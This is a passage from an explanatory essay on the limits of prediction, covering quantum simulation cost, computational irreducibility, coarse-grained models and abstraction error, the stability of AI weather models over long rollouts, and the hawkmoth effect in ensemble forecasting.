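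Six years later, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) raised the record by two qubits, to 50, in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*. They used JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. At full precision, the state would have filled 16,384 tebibytes of memory, eight times what they could use, so they stored each number in 2 bytes instead of 16, which in general makes the results less precise. A 300-qubit state would have more numbers than the observable universe has atoms.

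The work of exact simulation grows exponentially with the number of qubits but only in proportion to the lead time. Each operation takes roughly the same amount of work, so simulating twice as many operations takes about twice as long. A conventional computer can handle more qubits if they are only weakly entangled, because it can describe small groups of them almost separately. De Raedt and colleagues mention a simulator that handled some circuits of up to 100 qubits, but it calculated only a small fraction of the numbers that describe the state. A quantum computer would not need that long list of numbers, because its own qubits would represent the state.

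Chance creates a long list of a different kind. If 30 events can each go either way, there are about a billion possible sequences, and every further event doubles the number. Here the count really does grow exponentially with lead time, but a forecaster rarely needs the whole list. Random sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method, gives an estimate from a limited number of simulated futures. The forecaster picks each event's outcome at random with the right probability, follows that one future to the end, and repeats. If an outcome has probability *p* and the forecaster runs *N* futures, the typical error in the estimated probability is

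error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

This formula doesn't depend on the number of possible futures. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of a 50% probability is typically off by half a percentage point, whether there are a billion possible futures or 2³⁰⁰. The growing number of futures is therefore not a serious obstacle to answering most questions about probabilities. Sampling doesn't help in the same way with a general quantum state, because some of the numbers that describe it cancel others, and a random sample can miss the cancellation.

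Rare events still require a lot of computation. Ten thousand runs will probably contain no example of an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating that chance to within about 10% takes around 100 examples, and so 100 million runs. Jacques Laskar's 2,501 simulations of the solar system produced 25 or so possible collisions involving Mercury, enough to estimate their probability to within about a fifth, but a disaster with a one-in-100,000 chance would probably not have appeared in any of them. Forecasters can get by with fewer runs if they steer them towards the rare event and correct the probabilities afterwards, but they first need some idea of how the event comes about.

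### Computational irreducibility

A forecaster can sometimes skip the steps of a simulation, even when the system is chaotic. The doubling map is chaotic, but when started from 0.3 it cycles through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, in that order. A million is a multiple of four, so the value after a million steps is 0.8.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that, for many systems, finding out what they will do takes about as much work as running them step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility. His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Under the rule he numbered 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Starting from a single black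 cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks random in places. Anyone can predict the pattern perfectly by applying the rule, but there is no apparent simple formula for a distant row.

Wolfram bases his general claim on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that everything that happens is a computation and that no predictor's computations are more sophisticated than those of the systems it tries to predict. The principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, it doesn't determine how many steps a prediction takes, because two computers that can run the same programs may need very different amounts of time for the same task.

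Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. Given the first half of a pattern, it had to predict the rest. It did well where the pattern was simple, but elsewhere it was only roughly right, and small errors grew. This is weak evidence for irreducibility, since one small network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't mean there isn't one. Wolfram says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that a predictor can work out with little computation.

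In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting a cellular automaton called rule 110 is P-complete. This means that if many processors working together could quickly compute the state of rule 110 many steps ahead, they could also take any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time and solve it in a tiny fraction of that time. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. The result still allows smaller speedups, and it applies to rule 110, not to every complicated system.

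### Fast-forwarding a quantum system

Physicists have also asked whether quantum systems can be fast-forwarded, meaning simulated for a time *t* in fewer than about *t* steps. Several theorems show that no method can do this for every Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that describes a quantum system's rules.

*Lower Bounds for Unitary Property Testing with Proofs and Advice* (2024) gives a short proof that a simulator cannot reach time *t* while consulting the system's rules far fewer than *t* times. The proof uses two systems whose energies differ by an amount proportional to 1/*t*. They behave almost identically at first, but by time *t* their states are easy to tell apart, much as two clocks running at slightly different rates eventually show different times. A simulator that reached time *t* with far fewer than *t* consultations could therefore distinguish the two systems with fewer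 consultations than another theorem proves necessary.

This proof treats the rules as a black box that the simulator can query but not inspect. Both systems in the proof are very simple, and if their energies were written down, a physicist could calculate the state at any time from a short formula. The theorem therefore limits how fast a simulator can get information from the black box, but it does not show that there is no shortcut for simulating a system whose rules are known.

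Earlier proofs had mostly counted the total number of operations, so a quantum computer might still have saved time by doing many operations at once. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that this does not help for some Hamiltonians that the simulator can only query as a black box. The paper extends the result to Hamiltonians that the simulator can read in full, but only by assuming that certain calculations have no parallel shortcut. Its example is a hash chain, in which a computer scrambles a piece of data, scrambles the result, and so on. Cryptographers widely assume that nobody can skip steps in such a chain, but they have not proved it.

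These worst-case results show only that each class of Hamiltonians contains some that cannot be fast-forwarded. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) defines fast-forwarding as simulating a Hamiltonian with fewer resources than the minimum that suffices for every member of its class, which is easy for particular members. Chia and colleagues mention some types that a quantum computer can fast-forward exponentially.

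Even for an irreducible system, where no shortcut can replace step-by-step simulation, computing time need only grow in proportion to lead time. A computer that runs such a system a thousand times faster than nature does can forecast the next year in under nine hours and the next ten years in under four days. Irreducibility rules out forecasts for systems that no computer can run faster than nature does, but it doesn't set a fixed horizon for other systems.

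### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Unlike Laplace's intellect, any real predictor is part of the universe and can compute with only some of its matter. Vastola cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that simulating the universe since the Big Bang would take about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits. A machine made from a small part of the universe could not finish such a simulation in time to predict the events it simulates. This limit applies to simulating everything, and it doesn't prevent us from predicting an eclipse, because almost all of those bits are irrelevant to the eclipse.

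A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a computer must announce whether a lamp will be on at noon, and someone has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the computer announces. The announcement will be wrong however powerful the computer is and however complete its information about the wiring. This limit applies only to a forecaster whose forecast controls the lamp. A second computer whose forecast has no effect on the first computer or the lamp could predict both the announcement and whether the lamp will be on.

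A forecaster who understands how people will respond to a forecast can sometimes find one that remains true after it is announced. Suppose that some drivers avoid a bridge when they expect it to be crowded, so the share who take it is 80% minus half the share that a traffic service forecasts. If the service forecasts 80%, only 40% will take the bridge. If it forecasts 53⅓%, exactly that share will. No such forecast exists for the lamp, because it can only be on or off.

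In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no computer-based agent can work out its own prediction horizon in every chaotic environment. The argument combines chaos with two results in logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Ganguly defines the horizon as the longest time for which the agent's error stays within a tolerance from every starting state, and argues that finding it amounts to solving the halting problem.

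Ganguly presents a proof sketch that finding the horizon is as hard as the halting problem, but it omits the most important step, which is a method for turning any program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops.

The argument also conflicts with Ganguly's own assumption that the error grows at least exponentially, which puts an upper limit on the horizon. An agent that knew the growth rate would need to check its forecasts only up to that limit. Its search would have a known end, unlike the halting problem, which is hard because a program might run forever. Some environments are plausibly too complicated for an agent to find its horizon, but this sketch doesn't establish that.

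Even a complete proof would apply only to a method that must work in every environment, and people have already estimated the horizon in particular environments. For example, before Liao and Wang began their run, Liao's rule of 3 time units per term implied that they would need more than 3,333 terms to reach 10,000 units. They used 3,500, and the more precise run confirmed that the solution was reliable to the end.

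## What simplified models lose and gain

Forecasters who can't simulate a system exactly can often predict a simpler description of it. *Prediction* (2010) uses the example of the air in an office. Nobody can predict the paths of its 10²⁵ or so molecules, but the room's temperature an hour from now is much easier to predict.

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed state with one that has fewer, larger-scale variables. For example, one temperature can replace the positions and speeds of all the molecules. The detailed state can't be recovered from the temperature, because a vast number of detailed states share it. A simplified model calculates the next simplified state from the present one alone. Leaving out the details introduces errors, but it can also remove the variables in which errors grow fastest, so a simplified model sometimes forecasts better than a detailed one.

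### When a simplified model is exact

Suppose someone has two savings accounts and keeps track only of the total. If both accounts pay 5% a year, £200 becomes £210 after a year however the money is divided, so the new total can be predicted without knowing the division. If one account pays 10% and the other pays nothing, £200 could become anything from £200 to £220, so no rule that uses only the present total can be right in every case.

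In symbols, let *x* be the detailed state, F the rule by which it changes, C the coarse-graining and M the simplified model. The model is exact if, for every *x*,

C(F(*x*)) = M(C(*x*))

Abstraction error is the mismatch between simplifying the system's state after it takes a step (left) and simplifying the starting state before the model takes a step (right). In the example with unequal interest rates, a model that assumes 5% growth is £10 off if all the money is in one account. A better M cannot remove this error, because the same total can lead to different results.

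In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact simplifications of cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells that Stephen Wolfram uses to illustrate irreducibility. One of their examples is rule 146, which produces a pattern that looks random. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black.

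Under rule 146, three cells in a row can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were black one step earlier. Those five require seven black cells the step before, and nine the step before that. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black. A block is then black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. This relation between blocks is rule 128, a much simpler automaton in which every finite stretch of black loses one block from each end per step. Running rule 146 for three steps and then grouping the cells always gives the same result as grouping them first and running rule 128 for one step.

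### How abstraction error accumulates

Few simplified models are exact, so forecasters need to know how fast their errors build up. Suppose a model starts from the correct simplified state and makes an abstraction error of at most ε at each step. After one step, its total error is at most ε. The next step multiplies that error by at most L and adds up to ε again, which gives Lε + ε. After *T* steps the error is at most

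ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(*T*−1)) = ε(L^*T* − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply *T*ε. The table shows this upper limit with ε = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 66.5 |

When L is 0.5, each step halves the old error before adding a new one, so the limit on the total error settles at 0.02 and the model can run indefinitely. When L is 1, the limit grows steadily and reaches 0.2 after 20 steps. When L is 1.5, it passes 1 at the tenth step and reaches about 66 at the twentieth. Actual errors may be smaller because they partly cancel, and in a bounded system they would saturate long before reaching 66.

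Here L describes how strongly the model pushes nearby states apart, so coarse-graining can change both ε and L. Suppose a cruder model has five times the error per step of the model in the last column, 0.05, but an L of only 1.1. After five steps its error limit is higher, at 0.31 against 0.13. By the ninth step its limit is lower, and after ten steps it is 0.80 against 1.13. Leaving out details can therefore make a forecast worse at short lead times and better at long ones.

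### What happens to the dropped variables

Dropping a variable from a model does not stop it from affecting the ones that remain. Take the accounts that pay 10% and nothing. If the total rises from £200 to £210 in a year, the account that pays interest must have held £100 at the start and £110 at the end. It will earn £11 next year, so the total will be £221. In general,

next total = present total + 1.1 × last year's rise

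This rule is exact even though it leaves out the separate accounts, because past totals contain the missing information. But it needs two totals instead of one. In the first year there is no earlier total, so the forecaster has to treat the division of the money as random.

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism extends this idea to any system that follows fixed rules. It splits the rate of change of the remaining variables into three parts: one that depends on their present values, one that depends on their past values (the memory), and one that depends on the unknown starting values of the dropped variables (the noise). Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, stress that the resulting equation is an identity and that the memory and noise are not added artificially.

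Billiard balls illustrate why a simplified model can need memory. Suppose a forecaster tracks only three of the balls on a table. The second hits the seventh, which the forecaster is ignoring, and the seventh later hits the third. To predict the third ball's sudden change of course, a model without the seventh ball needs a record of where the second one was earlier.

Chorin and Stinis also show how a model that uses only averages can fail at long range. Their example is a pair of oscillators, like two weights on springs, whose motions affect each other. The forecaster knows the starting position and speed of one but has only a probability distribution for the other. Chorin and Stinis ran the full equations many times with different starting values for the unknown oscillator and averaged the results. The average motion of the known oscillator gradually died away as the starting information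 lost its value. They then replaced the unknown oscillator's influence with its average at each moment. The simplified model was accurate at first, but its oscillations never died away, so it kept predicting definite swings long after the true forecast had settled at the baseline.

The exact equation is no easier to solve than the original problem. Computing the memory requires following how the dropped variables evolve, which *Surrogate Trajectories Along Probability Flows* (2026) calls intractable in practice. *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016) treats the formalism as a starting point for approximations, since it saves no computation by itself. Modellers can leave memory out, but *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) argues that they must show that it is negligible. Memory is often negligible when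 the dropped variables change much faster than the others, because their influence resembles fresh random noise at each moment. The atmosphere meets this condition only roughly, since it has motions of every size between a small eddy and a cyclone.

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) explains that even the best possible model without memory has some error that training cannot remove. This error is the spread of outcomes that can follow from the same simplified state.

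### AI weather models over two years

Developers usually train AI weather models for forecasts of up to about two weeks, but users can continue a rollout for as long as they like. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight of these models for two years, or 2,920 six-hour steps, to see what went wrong. Most of the runs began on 1 January 2024.

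The table gives the number of days before each of three kinds of failure appeared in air temperature near the ground. In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value on the map grows exponentially. In a loss of seasonality, the weather departs too far from what is normal for the time of year. The third failure is too much energy in features smaller than 400 km.

| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality | Excess small-scale energy |
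|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 | none |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

Other variables failed at other times. In AIFS, the 500-hectopascal height became unstable after only 21 days. Pangu-Weather never became unstable, but its forecast settled into a single unchanging weather map, probably because its inputs contain no information about the date.

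In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess energy appeared first in small features and then spread to larger ones. Aurora and SFNO instead smoothed out random noise that the researchers added to the starting state. Aurora even produced realistic weather when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. Aurora's L is below 1 for errors of this kind.

A rollout can be stable without being a skilful forecast. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January but labelled it 1 June, both models moved to June conditions within days. After the first few weeks, a stable two-year rollout therefore shows weather that is plausible for the season but does not predict the weather on a particular date.

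One-step accuracy is also a poor guide to stability. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO without skip connections, which carry information directly from earlier to later parts of a network. This worsened short-forecast scores by only about 11% for Aurora and 5% for SFNO. But the temperature in the small Aurora lost its seasonality after as little as 8 days, and in the small SFNO after 78 days. In the accumulation formula, a model with a small ε can still fail because of its L.

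At least one of these failures comes from a specific fault in the model rather than from chaos in the atmosphere. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, studied FourCastNet 3, a newer model than the one Lehmann and colleagues tested. In the real atmosphere, the thickness of a layer of air between two pressures depends on its temperature and humidity, because warm air expands. FourCastNet 3 predicts heights, temperatures and humidity separately, so they can contradict each other. In all 20 runs that started in 2021, the contradiction passed a fixed threshold at least 58 days before the run crashed. When it passed that threshold, the average temperature near the ground was still close to normal.

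Once the threshold was passed, Wang and colleagues then corrected each output before feeding it back into the model. They moved the heights of upper layers up to a tenth of the way towards values consistent with the temperature and humidity. They also pulled abnormal tropical winds and surface temperatures back towards fixed ranges. All 40 corrected runs lasted the full two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed. The corrected runs kept 93 to 97% of the real variation in storm tracks, so the correction did not work by smoothing out weather variation. In preliminary tests on five other models, similar corrections improved four but did not stabilise the fifth, FuXi.

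### One long step instead of many

If repeated steps cause the trouble, a forecaster could try to reach the target date in a single step, but it is hard to find enough examples to learn from. Forty years of records contain about 58,000 six-hour steps but far fewer independent four-week periods, so a network trained on four-week steps tends to memorise its examples.

Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, generated more training data by running DLESyM, an AI model of the atmosphere and ocean, for 90 simulated years from each of 200 start dates. They discarded the roughly 14% of runs that became unstable and used about 11,000 of the remaining simulated years to train new models that make a long forecast in one step. One predicts the average weather for days 25 to 31, which takes DLESyM 126 steps. Another predicts the average for days 70 to 98, which takes DLESyM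 392 steps.

The new models take the daily averages of the past four days as input, to make up for information lost by averaging. DLESyM's own next step doesn't depend on such a history. The new models' dependence on past days is a practical example of the memory that appears when modellers drop variables.

At four weeks, training on 11,000 years instead of 40 reduced the error in predicted temperature by 14%. Martin and colleagues then tested the one-step models on new weather simulated by DLESyM, starting from imperfect measurements. The models scored within 3 to 7% of DLESyM itself, which shows that one step can do nearly as well as hundreds. The test doesn't show that one step can do better by avoiding accumulated model error, because DLESyM is a perfect model of the weather it simulates and has no such error here.

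The more informative tests used real weather from 2018 to 2022. After further training on real data, the one-step models forecast temperatures four weeks ahead about as well as ECMWF's physics-based system. All the methods were at best modestly better than climatology, and a simple linear model trained on both real and simulated weather beat the neural network. Martin and colleagues say their method is not yet a breakthrough.

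### Predictable patterns in irreducible automata

Simplification causes errors, but it can also make an unpredictable system predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 of Wolfram's elementary automata, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They found an exact simplification for 240 of them. When the simplified version was also one of the 256, it was never more complex than the original.

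Detail that a simplified model drops may still affect the original system. Under rule 146, changing a single cell can alter an ever larger area of the later pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld's blocks remain predictable because the grouping treats each block's changed pattern as the same as its original one.

However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only elementary automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible was rule 110, and their simplest description of it contains very little information. They grouped its cells in fives and counted a block as black only if its cells were white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every block is white after the first step. This prediction is exact, but it would be the same whatever rule 110 was computing. *Prediction* therefore overstates the result when it says that rule 110 becomes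 "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained.

A better argument uses two automata side by side. Each cell has a letter that changes by rule 110 and a digit that changes by rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, because running it includes running rule 110, but the digits alone are easy to predict. The example is artificial, but it proves that an irreducible system can have a simple but nontrivial part.

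In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has an exact simplification at a large enough scale, though it may not be useful, as rule 110 shows. The 16 automata they could not simplify include rule 30, Wolfram's standard example. They did not know whether limited computing power or something more fundamental had stopped them.

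### Forecasting without the small scales

Weather forecasters care mostly about large-scale patterns, so they could benefit if leaving out small ones slowed the growth of errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this slower error growth is a major reason AI weather models are so accurate. The models' training data omit fast, small-scale motion, so the models learn its average effect on larger systems without its rapid error growth. A physics-based model on a coarse grid needs hand-written rules for that average effect, and errors in those rules can outweigh the benefit of omitting small-scale motion.

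Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz proposed as a simple substitute for the atmosphere. Their version has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which change about ten times as quickly. One unit of time corresponds to about five days. They solved the equations in steps of 0.005 units, or 36 minutes, and recorded ten million steps.

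They then trained 12 neural networks of the same design, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. In each group, three networks learned from the slow variables alone and three from all 264 variables, with steps of 36 minutes, three hours or six hours. The table shows how quickly tiny errors in the slow variables grew in three of the forecasting networks, and how accurate those networks were over one step.

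| System | Step | Lyapunov exponent, per time unit | Time for an error to grow 2.7-fold | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | – | 21.9 | 5.5 hours | – |
| Network with all variables | 36 minutes | 26.8 | 4.5 hours | 0.038 |
| Network with slow variables only | 36 minutes | 3.1 | 1.6 days | 0.0056 |
| Network with slow variables only | 6 hours | 2.8 | 1.8 days | 0.048 |

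The network with all the variables and the shortest step behaved more like the true system. Tiny differences grew very fast in it, much as in the butterfly effect. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network that used only the slow variables and six-hour steps.

The backward networks support the same conclusion. Friction makes small differences fade, so running the true equations backwards makes them grow rapidly. Yet a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on the ERA5 weather record reconstructed earlier weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. They conclude that networks trained on coarse data learn a smoother system than the real one. In the Lorenz 96 model, the backward network with all the variables and the shortest time step did blow up.

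Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested Pangu-Weather's four existing networks without retraining them. They ran each network alone, starting from one date a month in 2020 and 2021. Forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Tiny differences grew much faster with one-hour steps, starting in small features and spreading to larger ones. The networks used the same data and grid, so they differed mainly in how much fast variation each had to reproduce.

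### Other explanations

These experiments show that networks trained on coarser data can make better forecasts, but the reason is less certain. The Lorenz 96 network with all the variables had the harder task of predicting 264 numbers instead of 8. With 36-minute steps, its error in the slow variables after a single step was about seven times that of the slow-only network. A perfect model with all the variables would have made no error, because the tests began from the exact state. Part of the difference therefore reflects how well a network of this size learned the full system, rather than an advantage of having less information.

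Faster error growth probably contributes too. At the rates in the table, a tiny error grows about 3.8-fold every six hours in the network with all the variables but only 1.15-fold in the slow-only networks. Even if their single steps had been equally accurate, the network with all the variables would soon have had larger errors. These rates apply only to tiny errors, though, so we can't use them to tell how much of the sevenfold difference comes from each cause.

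Pangu-Weather's results have a similar problem. The one-hour network had taken 48 steps when its forecasts stopped being useful, while the 24-hour network had taken only nine. More steps add more model error, regardless of the training data. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step from six hours to 36 minutes barely changed the error growth rate when the network was given only slow variables, so a shorter step alone did not restore the butterfly effect there.

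Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the fast error growth in the one-hour network is the real butterfly effect. The growth doesn't consistently start where rain is falling, and the network produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Some of the growth at high latitudes comes from instability in the network, and they say further study is needed to separate this from what the network learned about the weather. A better test would be to train similar networks on a kilometre-scale simulation with progressively more detail removed.

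Selz and Craig found that AI weather models miss the butterfly effect, and the experiments help to explain why. Missing scales are a more likely cause than anything peculiar to ERA5, which had been suggested as the problem because it combines a model with imperfect observations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure in networks trained on a climate model's output and on Lorenz 96, neither of which involves observations.

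Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider this failure an advantage for predicting large weather systems days ahead, but a fault in models meant to represent atmospheric physics, especially in long climate simulations. They also ask whether the missing physics explains why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes.

Slower error growth inside a model does not make the atmosphere more predictable. A model without the smallest eddies must give the same forecast for two states that differ only in those eddies. Once the weather from those states diverges, the forecast will be wrong for at least one of them, however small the model's L is. Lorenz made this argument in 1963 about states that observers cannot tell apart. The forecast's error here counts as abstraction error, and only information about the missing eddies could reduce it.

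## Whether probabilities make up for an imperfect model

A forecaster who can't say which of several futures will happen may still be able to say how likely each one is. The usual method is to run an ensemble. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, list models of weather, climate, financial markets and rivers among those used this way. Ensembles deal well with uncertainty about the starting state, but whether they can also deal with faulty equations is disputed.

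### From an ensemble to a probability

The forecaster first works out which starting states fit the measurements and how likely each is, then draws, say, 50 of them and runs the model from each. If it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain. Runs that stay close together indicate a confident forecast. Once the runs vary as much as the weather of past years, the ensemble is no more informative than the baseline.

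An ensemble's spread is trustworthy only if the real outcome behaves like one more run. Suppose a forecaster sorts nine runs from coldest to warmest. The real temperature can fall below them all, above them all, or in one of the eight gaps between them. Over many forecasts it should land in each of these ten places equally often, which puts it outside their range one time in five. If it lands outside two times in five, the ensemble is too narrow.

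Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The table compares two forecasters who each made 300 forecasts in a place where it rains every other day.

| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Rainy days, calibrated forecaster | Rainy days, overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
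| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who forecast 50% every day would also be calibrated. Forecasters also use measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 50% every day scores 0.25, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.143 and the overconfident one scores 0.25. With the Brier score as the error, skill is 0.43 for the calibrated forecaster and zero for the overconfident one. The overconfident forecaster can partly tell wet days from dry ones, since rain is more than twice as common after a forecast of 90% as after one of 10%, but the exaggerated probabilities cancel the benefit.

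### The fish pond

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that an ensemble can't make up for wrong equations. It gives Laplace's demon two apprentices, who have unlimited computing power and the same imprecise measurements. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations, while the Freshman's equations are slightly wrong.

The Freshman's problem is structural model error, meaning that the equations have the wrong form and no choice of parameters can correct them. One source of this error is the abstraction error in a coarse-grained model.

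The apprentices have to predict the number of fish in a pond. Let *x* be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman predicts next week's density with the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

*y* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The true rule is more complicated, but it reduces to a small correction of the Freshman's answer:

true density next week = 0.98*y* + 0.02*y*²

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. The gap is largest when the Freshman predicts 0.5 and the true density is 0.495.

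Frigg and colleagues picked a true starting density and 1,024 possible densities consistent with it. They ran them all forward under both rules and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal bins. The apprentices' distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The Senior Apprentice's distribution still gave a good idea of where the true density was, while the Freshman thought the true outcome very unlikely and gave high probabilities to densities that didn't occur.

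They then repeated the test from 2,048 starting points. At eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior Apprentice's in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as far off as in the first test.

This is called the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, describe it as sensitivity to the structure of a model, whereas the butterfly effect is sensitivity to the starting state. Frigg and colleagues consider the hawkmoth effect worse. A perfect model's probabilities become vaguer with time under the butterfly effect but stay reliable, while the hawkmoth effect can make probabilities precise but wrong.

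Even small errors in probabilities can be expensive. In the next part of the story, the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the density will be in after four weeks, when the two distributions still look alike. The casino pays out at the odds that the Freshman's probabilities imply, so a winning £1 bet on an event with a 1% chance returns £100. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. They know no more than the Freshman, and each bets a tenth of their money on every outcome within a certain range of odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven are at least ten times richer and two are broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 starting points, most of the casinos failed within a few rounds and the last closed after 40.

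The casino loses because underestimating the chance of an unlikely event costs it far more than it gains from overestimating the chance of the likely alternative. Suppose the Freshman gives an event a 1% chance when the true chance is 5%. Each £1 bet on the event returns £5 on average, so the casino loses £4, while it gains only about 4p from each £1 bet against the event.

### What went wrong in the pond

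Small errors in the logistic map double each week on average. At that rate, an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to 0.64 by the eighth, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. The Freshman's rule is therefore too inaccurate for an eight-week forecast, even though it looks nearly perfect on a graph.

Frigg and colleagues also gave the Freshman the exact starting density, and the forecasts still failed. The table shows one such case, where the true starting density is 0.3. In the last column, the Freshman's model starts from 0.299624 instead.

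| Week | True density | Freshman's model, from 0.3 | Freshman's model, from 0.299624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The wrong model forecasts far better from a suitably chosen, slightly wrong start, much as GraphCast did when researchers used hindsight to adjust its starting states. In the pond, such a start always exists. Both rules stretch each half of the range over the whole range, so under each rule any sequence of "below one half" and "above one half" belongs to exactly one starting density. Every true starting density therefore has a counterpart that produces the same sequence under the Freshman's model. The counterpart is at most about 0.005 away, and the model's forecast from it stays within about 0.005 of the truth indefinitely.

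In this example, the faulty equations do no more harm than an extra uncertainty of 0.005 in the starting density. The Freshman's ensemble went badly wrong because it allowed for errors of measurement but not for errors in the equations. If the Freshman had spread the starting densities 0.005 wider, at least one run could have stayed close to the truth. The eight-week forecast would have been very vague, but much less misleading. Forecasters can't count on such a simple correction in a real system, where the true rule is unknown and may have no close match among the model's trajectories.

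### Whether the example generalises

Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is widespread. A system is structurally stable if, after any small enough change to its equations, the new trajectories can be matched with the original ones so that each pair stays close together. Mathematicians have proved that smooth flows on closed two-dimensional surfaces typically have this property, but such flows can't be chaotic. There is no such guarantee in higher dimensions, where Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems are structurally unstable and have no structurally stable system close to them.

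Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume a nonlinear model is unstable until someone shows otherwise. They admit that the last step of the argument, from unstable equations to misleading probabilities, is plausible but unproved.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker condition than chaos. In a chaotic system, almost every small error in the starting state grows exponentially. A system can lack structural stability because of a single kind of change to its equations, and the definition doesn't specify how quickly or how far the forecasts go wrong. They also object that the largest error over one step is a weak measure of how close two models are.

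The pond example supports their first objection. The true rule and the Freshman's can be matched as the definition requires, with matched trajectories never more than about 0.005 apart. The forecasts still fail, because two models with closely matching trajectories can give very different forecasts from the same start. The theorems about structural stability therefore don't explain the example that Frigg and colleagues use to introduce them.

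In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) challenge what they call a general argument against a broad range of models, presumably aimed at climate models. Their companion paper, *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg, 2016), treats it as an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how closely the pond resembles a climate model. The two are meant to answer different kinds of question. The Freshman wants to know the density in a particular week, starting from a known state, while climate modellers mostly want to know how long-run averages will change as greenhouse gases build up.

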